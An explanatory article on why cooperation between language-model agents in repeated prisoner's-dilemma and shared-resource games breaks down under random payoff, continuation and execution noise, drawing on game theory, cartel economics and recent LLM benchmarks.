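# Cooperation between language-model agents under random noise: why it breaks down and how it can be made more robust

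## What does stable cooperation mean for language-model agents, and what counts as noise?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a description of a situation and its history and chooses the next action. When several such agents act for different owners, their interests partly conflict. Researchers who study cooperation among them ask when an agent will give up a gain for itself that would harm the others more than it helps the agent. They mostly use games from game theory, which are small models of who can do what and how much each player gains or loses from each outcome. The standard models keep these payoffs fixed. Outside the laboratory, prices jump, partners drop out, orders get lost and stocks shrink, often at random, and agents that cooperate under steady conditions may stop cooperating under these.

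Suppose that two manufacturers each use an agent to buy the same component from one supplier with limited monthly output. Each month, an agent can order what its firm needs or order extra to stockpile. If both order only what they need, the supplier fills both orders at the usual price. If only one stockpiles, its firm builds up a reserve while the other firm's production line stands idle. If both stockpile, the price rises and both firms have to wait for parts. Neither agent knows how many more months the arrangement will last. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which many AI assistants share a software service that caps the rate of requests, and the service slows for all of them if too many use it heavily. The assistants cannot negotiate with one another, and they act too fast for their users to approve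 each step.

### The games and the threshold for cooperation

Each month of the purchasing arrangement is a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperating here means ordering only what the firm needs. The payoffs are usually T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so an agent that cares only about its own points defects in a one-off game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four one-off dilemmas, and all but the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

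Repetition changes the sum. Let δ, the continuation probability, be the chance that another round follows the present one (a paper that gives a stopping probability w means 1 − δ). The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Suppose that both agents follow a harsh rule called grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. An agent that keeps cooperating expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

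An agent that defects today collects T once and P in every later round:

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and gathering the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

So the two purchasing agents can sustain cooperation if each expects at least an even chance of another month's business. The threshold depends on the payoffs, so values of δ are hard to compare across papers. Tewolde and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which again give a threshold of 1/2, and continue each game with probability 0.8. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 3, 2, 0 and −1, which lower the threshold to 1/3.

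Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by cooperating alone. The argument also requires that the agents have no known last month. If both know that month ten is the last, both will defect in it, because neither can be punished afterward. Since they will defect in month ten regardless, defection in month nine goes unpunished too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month back to month one.

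*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) defines a "partner" as a strategy that cooperates fully with a copy of itself and against which no opponent can earn more than the copy does. When two partners play each other, neither can gain by ceasing to cooperate. Stable cooperation also requires that agents resume cooperating after something has gone wrong, which the two manufacturers would want to know about their agents but the definition does not cover.

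Larger groups require other games, such as the public-goods game. Each of n players either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor k and splits it equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. With k = 2 and n = 4, each contributed unit returns half a unit to the contributor and two units to the group in total.

In a shared-resource game, players harvest from a stock, such as a forest, that regrows from what they leave. In Willis and colleagues' version, a full stock regrows completely after restrained harvesting, but a single round in which everyone harvests intensively empties it permanently.

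### How a language model plays

In each round, a program sends the model a prompt containing the rules and the history so far, extracts an action from the reply, calculates the payoffs and adds them to the history. Pal and colleagues call the two moves L and R in their prompts to avoid hinting at the textbook game. They list the points for each combination of moves, report the previous round and ask for a single character without explanation. Other experimenters want to see the agents' reasoning. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, the agents write a justification for each move.

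Studies differ in how much history they show the agents. Agents see every past action in Yue and colleagues' study, the last three rounds in Tewolde and colleagues' study, and only one round in Pal and colleagues' main experiment. An agent has no access to history that the program leaves out of the prompt, so an agent that sees one round cannot tell a partner's first defection from its tenth.

Willis and colleagues instead have models describe a strategy in plain language and then translate it into Python code, which plays all 20 rounds. A developer can read the code and reject it before it runs. But the code may not respond sensibly to a disturbance that its conditions do not cover.

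A language model also adds its own randomness, because it generates text by sampling each piece from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Pal and colleagues set it to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fixed the random seed, which should make replies nearly repeatable. They then asked for an opening move 50 times, and Gemini cooperated 41 times and defected nine times. A partner that meets one of those defections can't know that the same request usually produces cooperation. This randomness also affects experimental results, so *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) runs each configuration several times.

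Pal and colleagues describe such behaviour by recording how often a model cooperates in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The same five numbers define the best-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect, each pair lists the player's own last move first, and the entries are probabilities of cooperating.

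| Strategy | Rule | Opening | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect in every round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but let a defection pass with small probability q | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
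| Win-stay lose-shift | Repeat the last move after earning T or R, switch after P or S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | Answer a defection by defecting once, then cooperate again regardless | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Forgiver can restore cooperation after a defection, but Pal and colleagues report that it stops being an equilibrium once there is any chance of the game ending. In an endless game without errors, a partner that defects in every round against Forgiver earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3, which is what it would have earned by cooperating. If the game might end, the early 5 counts for more than the later 1, so defecting earns slightly more than cooperating. Grim trigger remains an equilibrium down to δ = 1/2, but it never restores cooperation after a defection.

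### What counts as noise

Duong and Han (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices*, attribute random payoffs to fluctuating environments, behavioural errors and incomplete information. Grouping these causes together simplifies the mathematics, but a purchasing agent has to distinguish them, because a price rise calls for a different response from a rival's mistyped order. It also matters whether a disturbance affects all the agents or only one, whether they learn of it before or after they act, and whether they know how likely it is.

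The effect of uncertainty on cooperation can depend on which agents have it. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (2021), two learning programs played either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best as long as the other player also cooperates. Each program received a signal of which game it was, and that signal could be noisy. When both signals were noisy enough, the programs could settle on an outcome that gave both high rewards. When only one program's signal was noisy, that program ended up always cooperating, while the other defected in every prisoner's dilemma.

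Payoff noise is random variation in the payoff from a given outcome. *Evolving Personalities in Chaos* (2026) defines a crisis that, with a set probability, multiplies every payoff for both players by a factor below one, and a separate surge that multiplies T alone. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), each agent sees only its own payoff, after the move, and knows the family of distributions behind it but not the averages. Purchasing agents are often in a similar position, because each sees its own invoice and not its rival's. An agent that learns this month's price before it moves can choose to defect in the months when defecting has the highest payoff. If it learns the price afterwards, it can act only on what it expects the price to be.

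Continuation noise is random variation in δ itself. When δ is fixed and announced at 0.8, the last round is random but the agents know the exact odds, and the threshold condition already accounts for that. Pal and colleagues tried stopping probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, holding the value fixed within each experiment, so their comparison tests how models respond to different known odds. For the purchasing agents, continuation noise would mean that the supplier's financial health varies from month to month and nobody can state the odds of another round. Both agents might read the news before ordering, or one might know privately that its firm is about to leave.

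An execution error turns an intended move into its opposite. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) applies this error to every move with probability ε. At ε = 0.05, two players who both intend to cooperate will produce at least one defection in about 9.75% of rounds (1 − 0.95²). *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) allows only intended cooperation to fail, for instance because a player lacks the means to help. The two versions are not interchangeable, because one-sided errors can only lower the observed rate of cooperation.

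Set-ups also differ in whether players know about their own errors. In the model of Zagorsky and colleagues, the player who errs does not notice, so the partner reacts to a defection the player does not know it made. A language-model agent whose prompt lists the moves actually played would see its mistake and could make amends. Experimenters therefore need to state whether the agent is shown the moves it intended or the moves actually played.

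Misperception occurs when a player makes its intended move but the other player receives wrong information about it. In *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014), neither player sees the other's action. Each receives a private signal, good or bad, which is sometimes wrong, so mutual cooperation can produce four different pairs of signals. A player's payoff gives it no further information about the other's action, because it depends only on the player's own move and signal. A public log can establish who defected after an execution error, but after a misperception the two agents hold different histories, and neither has an obvious reason to doubt its own.

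An environmental shock is a sudden loss of a shared resource that no agent caused. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, built such shocks into an apple-harvesting game. At one, two or three moments in an episode, the software removed apples from every tree that had more than one, taking each apple with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The loss affects the whole group, and players find out when the apples are gone. They may also blame the wrong cause, because the game also included a program that harvested without restraint throughout, and a tree thinned by a shock looks much like one thinned by overharvesting.

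Predictable change differs from all of these because the agents know its timing and size in advance. For example, T might be 5 in odd months and 4 in even months, with both agents knowing the schedule. A good test of randomness would compare this schedule with one in which a fair coin picks 5 or 4 each month. An experiment that compares the coin with a constant T cannot separate the harm of unpredictability from the harm of variation. No published experiment on language-model agents appears to have compared random change with matched predictable change, so the claim that random change does more damage is still a hypothesis.

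### Measuring fragility

Fragility is the fall in cooperation, or the failure to recover it, when an experimenter adds noise and keeps all else equal. The simplest measure is the cooperation rate without noise minus the rate with noise. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses this measure for populations of strategies written by language models, counting how often a population settles on cooperative strategies. Its results show that the measure can be misleading in small samples. One configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to become more cooperative under noise in a sample of 100, but in a sample of 500 its cooperation rate fell by six percentage points. If the runs are independent and the rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference is about seven points with 100 runs per condition and three with 500, so even the six-point fall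 is only about two standard errors from zero.

A drop in the average rate does not reveal whether the agents recover. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, therefore track a measure of collective welfare over time, such as the number of apples, once with the disturbance and once without. They divide the area under the disturbed curve by the area under the calm one, separately for the decline (F) and for the recovery (G), and combine the two:

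J = (t + F·a + G·b)/(t + a + b).

Here t is the time at which the shock arrives, a is the time from the shock to the low point, and b is the time from the low point to the end of the recovery window. A score of 1 means that the shock made no difference. The calm steps before the shock count in full, which inflates the score of a group that the shock hits late. For example, if F = 0.6 over 20 steps and G = 0.8 over 80 steps, J is 0.88 when the shock comes at step 100 and 0.80 when it comes at step 20, although damage and repair are identical.

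The choice of baseline is a bigger worry. In their 2025 comparison of people with language models, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues scored every group against the same baseline, the median across the four groups. This allows the groups to be ranked on overall performance, but a group that harvests badly without shocks will score low even if shocks don't affect it. The score therefore mixes generally poor harvesting with fragility. Measuring fragility alone requires comparing each group with its own runs without shocks.

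Studies of shared resources usually measure cooperation by survival. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which introduced the widely used GovSim test, defines survival time as the number of months the stock stays above a collapse level, and survival rate as the share of runs that last all twelve months. Both figures are needed because an average survival time can hide large differences between runs. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), three runs of one mixed group of models lasted 3, 4 and 12 months, and the average of 6.3 doesn't show that one run lasted the full year. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) adds a "reserve gap", which measures how far and for how long the stock falls below the level at which it regrows fastest. This distinguishes a group that never strained its resource from one that spent the year close to collapse.

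A group's survival need not track its cooperation rate. In the forest game of Willis and colleagues, the equations imply that a nearly exhausted stock grows back only while more than two thirds of the players show restraint, so in a large group a drop from 70 to 65 per cent can lead to collapse instead of recovery. In some runs of *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents with altruistic instructions starved because they harvested too little from a fast-growing resource.

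## Does random variation weaken the reason to cooperate?

The threshold of one half for the two purchasing agents assumes that T and δ never change. If they vary from month to month, an agent can gain more by defecting in the worst months, even though cooperating is better on average. If the agents stop cooperating in those months, the future becomes less valuable, and they may then gain more by defecting in the better months too. This can happen even though both agents see every order and so cannot mistake an accident for a defection.

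### The incentive condition when T and δ vary

Take the standard payoffs, δ = 0.55 and two agents that both follow grim trigger. An agent that defects today gains T − R = 2 points. From next month on it earns P instead of R for as long as the business lasts, and that loss is worth

δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) = (0.55 × 2)/0.45 = 2.44

points today. The loss exceeds the gain, so both agents cooperate, with 0.44 points to spare.

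Now let T and δ take new values each month, Tₜ and δₜ, which both agents learn before they order. Each draw is independent of the one before, and δ̄ is the average of δ. If the agents expect to cooperate in a share q of future months, cooperating in month t pays when

Tₜ − R ≤ δₜ × q(R − P)/(1 − δ̄).

The left side is the gain from defecting this month, and the right side is the value of the future cooperation that defecting would destroy. A higher T raises the gain, and a lower δ reduces the value of future cooperation. The share q links the months because an agent that expects less cooperation later has less to lose by defecting now.

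Grim trigger gives cooperation its best chance here, because an agent can always secure at least P by defecting, and no punishment can leave it with less than the P it gets under grim trigger. Milder rules deter less. Against tit-for-tat, for instance, an agent could defect once to gain 2, lose 3 by cooperating through one month of retaliation, and then return to mutual cooperation. At δ = 0.55, that later loss is worth only 1.65 today, less than the gain, so tit-for-tat could not sustain cooperation between these two agents even in a steady environment.

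### A varying payoff and a varying chance of another month

Suppose the supplier sometimes warns of a shortage, which makes a private stockpile worth more. T is 4.3 in an ordinary month and 5.7 in a shortage month, with equal chances, so it still averages 5. In a shortage month, defecting gains 2.7, which is more than the 2.44 that unbroken future cooperation is worth. Both agents therefore defect in shortage months, and each can work out that the other will. They can then cooperate in at most half of future months, so q falls to 1/2 and the value of the future falls to 1.22. This is less than the 1.3 gained by defecting in an ordinary month, so the agents defect in every month, even though T is never more than 14 per cent from its average.

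Continuation noise can do the same. Suppose T is 5 again, and news about the supplier's finances sets δ at 0.35 or 0.75 with equal chances, an average of 0.55. Cooperation in every month from the next one on would be worth 2/0.45 = 4.44 points at the start of that month. After bad news, the agents discount this to 0.35 × 4.44 = 1.56 points, less than the 2 they gain by defecting, so they defect. This halves the value of future cooperation to 2.22 points. After good news, the agents discount that to 0.75 × 2.22 = 1.67 points, which is also less than 2, so they defect then too. If they expected cooperation in every later month, they would cooperate after good news, since 0.75 × 4.44 = 3.33, so cooperation fails in good months only because it fails in bad ones.

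If the swings are smaller, so that T stays below 5.44 or δ stays above 0.45 with its average unchanged, the agents cooperate every month. Cooperation survives larger swings when the agents expect to deal with each other for longer. In the games of Tewolde and colleagues, which continue with probability 0.8, defecting gains 1 point now and loses 4 later, so T would have to rise from 3 to above 6 before payoff noise removed the incentive to cooperate. An experiment with such patient players could find no effect of payoff noise, even though the noise might still disrupt cooperation where δ is lower.

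Whether the agents keep cooperating depends as much on when they learn of a change as on how large it is. If they learn T only from the invoice, after ordering, risk-neutral agents, which care only about their average points, expect to gain 2 by defecting and to lose 2.44. These are the same values as in the steady case, so they keep cooperating. They also keep cooperating if they learn δ too late to act on it. The supplier's early warning of shortages therefore breaks up the firms' cooperation, even though each firm would probably want to have it.

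These calculations assume that both agents make the same move each month, but they can do better by taking turns. In the payoff example, both could cooperate in ordinary months and alternate in shortage months, with one stockpiling while the other orders only what it needs. The agent that isn't stockpiling could gain only P − S = 1 by doing so too, and it gets to stockpile in the next shortage. At δ = 0.55 neither agent gains by deviating from this plan, and each averages about 2.9 points a month, compared with 3 under full cooperation. However, they would have to settle who stockpiles first, which is hard for agents that cannot talk to each other.

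### Random demand and interest rates in cartels

Economists worked out this mechanism for tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects a price cut to start a price war. This hurts customers, but the firms are cooperating with each other in the same sense as before.

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) models firms that face randomly varying demand. The firms observe demand and then set their prices simultaneously, and the firm with the lowest price can take the whole market. When N firms share the market equally, a firm that slightly undercuts the others multiplies its profit by about N. That gain often grows with demand. The price war that follows costs the firm the same whatever demand is today, because today's demand doesn't help predict tomorrow's. So above some level of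 demand, the firms cannot sustain the monopoly price.

Firms that can choose any price lower it in a boom just enough to remove the temptation, and no price war breaks out. If firms can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive price, they must compete in booms. This reduces their future profits, which weakens the threat of a price war, so they can collude at fewer levels of demand. The purchasing agents are like this second group of firms, because the prisoner's dilemma has no option between cooperating and defecting.

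Rotemberg and Saloner dispute the common belief that price wars break out in recessions. They point to the American car industry, where a competitive model of pricing fits the boom year 1955 and a collusive one fits 1954 and 1956. Their other main case is an 1880s railroad cartel on the route from Chicago to New York. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the competing lake route stayed closed for 69, 58 and 61 days after the start of April and the railroads carried a lot of grain. This fits the theory only loosely, because the lakes also stayed closed for 58 days in 1883 and the cartel held. The evidence is also limited to seven years of one cartel, and the railroads' price cuts could themselves have drawn grain away from the ships.

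*Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2007) studies the equivalent of continuation noise for firms that collude on prices. The weight that firms put on next period's profit, δ, depends on the interest rate, and firms observe a new random δ before each pricing decision. Spreading δ out around the same average never raises collusive profits and can lower them. Profits cannot exceed the monopoly level, so a high δ cannot make up for the profit lost when δ is low. Lower average profits weaken the threat of future price wars, which lowers profits again.

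Having intermediate options can greatly affect how much cooperation survives. Under the condition Dal Bó derives, two firms with δ at 0.35 or 0.75 can keep the full monopoly profit when δ is high and about 64 per cent of it when δ is low, an average of 82 per cent. The purchasing agents, facing the same coin toss, sustained no cooperation. If they could order slightly more than they need instead of choosing between restraint and stockpiling, they too might lose only some cooperation in bad months.

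Volatility can also help cooperation. Let δ be 0.48 and T a constant 4.9. An agent that defects gains 1.9 now and loses 1.85 later, so the agents never cooperate. If a coin toss sets T at 3.9 or 5.9 each month instead, they can cooperate in the low months, when defecting gains 0.9 and loses 0.92. *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2002), an earlier and longer version of the interest-rate paper, gives a similar counterexample for a game with three moves and two levels of cooperation. Raising half of some intermediate values of δ and lowering the other half increased the players' average payoff from 3.82 to 3.97, because the lowered values could still support the lower level of cooperation and the raised ones could now support the higher level. Random variation therefore endangers cooperation that steady conditions already support, but it may create some where they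 support little or none.

### Is predictable change any safer?

In both purchasing examples, a coin flip determined each month's value. Suppose instead that the two values alternate and both agents know the schedule.

When T alternates between 4.3 and 5.7, the high months fail as before, because the gain from defecting (2.7) still exceeds the value of future cooperation (2.44). In a low month, the next chance to cooperate is now two months away, so future cooperation is worth 2δ²/(1 − δ²) = 0.87, down from 1.22 under random draws. This is less than the 1.3 gained by defecting, so the low months fail too. When δ alternates between 0.35 and 0.75, future cooperation is worth 1.66 in a month at 0.35, which is less than the gain of 2 from defecting. Once those months fail, it is worth only 0.71 in a month at 0.75, so those months fail too. In these two examples, cooperation fails because of the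 variation itself, whether or not the variation is predictable.

Slightly different payoffs separate the two. In the first two rows of the table δ is 0.55 throughout.

| What varies | Random draw, known before the move | Known alternation |
|---|---|---|
| T is 4.3 or 5.7 | No cooperation | No cooperation |
| T is 4.1 or 5.9 | Cooperation when T is 4.1 | No cooperation |
| δ is 0.35 or 0.75, with T = 5 | No cooperation | No cooperation |
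| δ is 0.35 or 0.75, with T = 4.6 | Cooperation when δ is 0.75 | Cooperation in every month |

In the second row, the random draw does less harm than alternation, because a good month may follow a good month, whereas under alternation a bad month always does. In the fourth row, alternation does less harm, because the agents know that a good month follows every bad one, which gives them enough to look forward to when δ is low. Incentives alone therefore do not support a general rule that random change is worse than predictable change. The order in which good and bad months arrive can matter more than whether the agents know that order.

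For cartels facing demand swings, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, conclude that known cycles are worse than random ones. They let demand be a fraction ε above or below its average. With two firms and random swings, full collusion requires

δ ≥ (1 + ε)/(2 + ε).

For swings of 30 per cent, this raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.565. If high and low demand alternate on a known schedule, the threshold under their condition is about 0.585. At the top of a known cycle, the gain from cheating is highest, and the price war would begin in a slump, when there is less profit to lose.

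*The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) complicates the claim that collusion is most at risk in booms. It finds that the gain from cheating peaks in booms, but firms have most trouble colluding in recessions, because they forgo relatively little profit by starting a price war then. At the same level of demand, firms charge less when demand is falling than when it is rising. Dal Bó finds the same asymmetry for interest rates. In his example, two firms know that δ will cycle through 0.55, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.35. They can collude fully at 0.55 when δ is rising, but when it is falling they can sustain only about 87 per cent of the monopoly profit at that value.

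Predictable change is therefore safer for cooperation when payoffs are rising. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if demand grows at a known rate g, firms behave as if δ were (1 + g)δ. The same holds for the purchasing agents if all their payoffs grow together. Growth of 10 per cent a month lowers their threshold from 0.50 to about 0.45, while shrinkage of 10 per cent raises it to about 0.56, which is enough to end cooperation at δ = 0.55 even without noise. However, growth may also attract new competitors, and the prospect of their arrival makes collusion harder.

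Random changes can also affect what firms expect of the future, if one month gives information about the next. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) models demand that switches at random between fast and slow growth. The highest prices that firms can sustain may rise in booms if fast growth tends to continue, and may fall if slow growth tends to follow. Similarly, a purchasing agent that expects a shortage would need to know whether shortages cluster before it could estimate how much future cooperation is worth.

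The players don't cause the variation in any of these models, but variation that they do cause can strengthen cooperation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that learn from rewards in a game with a productive state and a degraded state. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a benefit, b_A in the productive state and a smaller b_B in the degraded one. Mutual cooperation preserves or restores the productive state, and any defection leads to the degraded state in the next round. The programs see only the current state, not the partner's last move, yet always cooperating is stable if they weight the next round's reward by more than c/(b_A − b_B). With c = 1 and benefits of 3 and 1, the threshold is 1/2. Cooperation can be stable because defecting reduces the benefit a player can receive in the next round, a penalty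 that is absent when the good and bad states arrive by chance.

### A known last month

Certainty harms cooperation most when agents know when their interaction will end. If a supply arrangement continues each month with probability 0.9, it lasts ten months on average. An agent that defects gains 2 immediately but loses an expected 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18 in later months, so the agents have ample reason to cooperate. They have no such reason under a contract fixed at ten months. Both will defect in month ten because there is no later month to protect, which removes the reason to cooperate in month nine, and so on back to month one. Game theorists call this backward induction.

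A random ending can sustain cooperation only if every month might be followed by another. Suppose the arrangement may stop in any month but the contract certainly expires after month fifty. Month fifty would then be a known last month, and the same reasoning works backward from it.

Backward induction also requires each agent to expect the other to carry the reasoning through every step. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate until month eight does better by cooperating for most of the contract than by defecting from the start. Whether language models use backward induction when a prompt names the last round is an empirical question.

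People often do not behave as theory predicts. Kloosterman (2019), in *Cooperation in stochastic games*, tested a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a random element that changed what players could expect of the future. Experienced subjects cooperated more when, in theory, their beliefs about the future should support cooperation, but they also kept cooperating in games that had reached a point where no equilibrium allowed it. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues let people change their moves almost continuously and found that cooperation was easier to achieve and sustain with a known ending than with a random one, the opposite of the prediction. Subjects did start defecting near the known end, but they started later as they gained experience, whereas backward induction predicts that they would start earlier.

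## How does noise make a cooperating partner look like a defector?

So far both purchasing agents have seen every order, and cooperation failed only when defecting earned more. Firms often see much less. If the supplier keeps its order book private, each agent must infer the other's move from its own monthly results, and a bad month can have causes unrelated to the other firm.

Suppose an agent that orders only what it needs earns 3 points a month if its partner does the same and 0 if its partner stockpiles. Late lorries, faulty parts and exchange rates add normally distributed noise to this payoff, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5. The agent retaliates whenever its payoff falls below 1.5, halfway between 3 and 0. Noise alone pushes the payoff that low in 15.9 per cent of the months in which the partner cooperates. If two such agents face independent noise, the chance that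 neither retaliates by mistake in a given month is 0.841² = 0.71, and the chance that neither does so in ten months is about 3 per cent.

The agents could require stronger evidence before judging that a partner has defected. With a threshold of 0, false alarms fall to 2.3 per cent, and the chance that neither agent raises one in ten months rises to 63 per cent, but each agent misses half of all real defections. Collecting evidence over several months before reacting would reduce both kinds of mistake but would delay their response.

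Suppose the supplier announces a surcharge that will cut every payoff by 2 points next month. Cooperation will yield 1 on average and a partner's defection −2, so the agent lowers its threshold from 1.5 to −0.5, and the surcharge causes no extra false alarms. If the same surcharge arrives unannounced and unexplained, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of retaliating against a cooperating partner. Predictable change is safer here, which was not true of incentives. But a random surcharge would do no more harm than a scheduled one if the supplier itemised it on the invoice, because the agent only needs to learn of the change before it judges its partner.

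### Price wars that nobody started

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, used this problem to explain price wars. In their model, cartel members restrict their output to keep the price high, but no firm sees what the others produce. They all see the market price, which depends on total output and on random demand that nobody observes. A low price could mean that demand was low or that a member secretly overproduced. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all return to the larger outputs they would choose without a cartel, then restrict output again after a fixed number of periods.

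In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war starts with a fall in demand. The firms can work this out, but they punish anyway because if they excused a low price on the grounds that everyone must have been honest, overproducing would become safe and each firm would do it.

In Green and Porter's example with weekly prices, low demand alone pushes the price below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks. Ten-week price wars then break out about once a year and take up a fifth of the time. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. Rotemberg and Saloner also used that industry as evidence, but they attribute its price wars to high demand that every firm could see. In Green and Porter's model, price wars start when demand is low and firms cannot observe it.

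The purchasing agents would be in the same bind if the supplier published a monthly stock report. Let the report suggest stockpiling with probability φ = 0.159 when both agents showed restraint and φ′ = 0.841 when one of them stockpiled. Both agents see the report and follow grim trigger. As long as they cooperate, their future is worth

v = (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − φ))

more than permanent defection. An agent that defects gains T − R and raises the chance of losing v from next month on by φ′ − φ, so cooperating pays when T − R ≤ δ(φ′ − φ)v. With the standard payoffs this becomes

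δ ≥ 1/(1 + φ′ − 2φ) = 0.66,

compared with 0.50 when the agents see each other's orders. Even above this threshold, a false report ends cooperation for good after about six months on average. The agents can punish for a limited time instead, but a short punishment deters less. At δ = 0.9 they need at least three months of it after each bad report, and they then cooperate in about two months out of three.

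Firms in a cartel have the advantage of all seeing the same price, so they start and end the price war together. Agents that see only their own invoices lack this advantage, so one may retaliate after a month that went well for the other. The other then has an 84 per cent chance of detecting this real defection and retaliating in turn.

A shared log of orders would prevent these false alarms. An agent that can see its partner's restraint has no reason to blame the partner for a bad payoff, however noisy payoffs are. To test whether models mistake bad luck for defection, an experimenter therefore has to hide the partner's move and show only the payoff. Pal and colleagues tell the model which moves both players made in the previous round, so adding payoff noise to their prompt could change what the model expects to gain by defecting, but it could not disguise the partner's move.

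### How one error becomes a feud

A log helps less with execution errors, because the defection it records actually happened. Suppose agent A means to order what its firm needs, but a software fault adds a zero to the quantity. The table follows the two agents from the month before the error, first with both playing tit-for-tat and then with both playing win-stay lose-shift.

| Rule and agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
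|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, A | C | D (error) | C | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat, B | C | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift, A | C | D (error) | D | C | C |
| Win-stay lose-shift, B | C | C | D | C | C |

Under tit-for-tat, in round 3 B copies A's defection from round 2, while A copies B's cooperation. They swap roles every round after that. Each agent alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round.

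Only another error can break the pattern. If the agent that was about to defect cooperates by mistake, full cooperation returns. If the agent that was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both agents defect in every round until a further error sets them alternating again. Both mistakes are equally likely, so over a long game the agents spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection:

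¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two tit-for-tat players under noise earn the same as two players who toss a coin for every move. As long as errors occur, this payoff does not depend on how often they occur. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

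Rarer errors delay the damage. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, the first error occurs after about 50 rounds on average. Games in the study by Tewolde and colleagues lasted five rounds on average, and at this error rate a five-round game has a less than 10 per cent chance of containing an error. An experiment with such short games could easily miss the problem.

The effect of noise does show up in longer games. In Robert Axelrod's second computer tournament, around 1980, tit-for-tat finished ahead of 62 other programs in matches that averaged 151 rounds. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original code and flipped each move with a probability of 1 per cent. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit-for-tat lost first place, finishing behind a program by Otto Borufsen that works much like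 it but has routines for escaping from alternating and mutual defection. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would have built in some forgiveness if the rules had mentioned errors.

Errors also give an agent less reason to play tit-for-tat. Against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent does better by always cooperating than by playing tit-for-tat itself, because it doesn't retaliate after an accidental defection and so doesn't start a cycle of retaliation. Many other cooperative rules are less affected by errors. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* reports that when errors are vanishingly rare, almost all the partner strategies it describes remain approximately in equilibrium.

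### How much forgiveness is safe?

Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would ignore A's faulty order. But a partner that defects every other round never triggers retaliation, and it averages 4 points while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, show that even win-stay lose-shift can settle into a repeating pattern against tit-for-two-tats. At the standard payoffs, win-stay lose-shift then averages 2.75 points and tit-for-two-tats 1.5.

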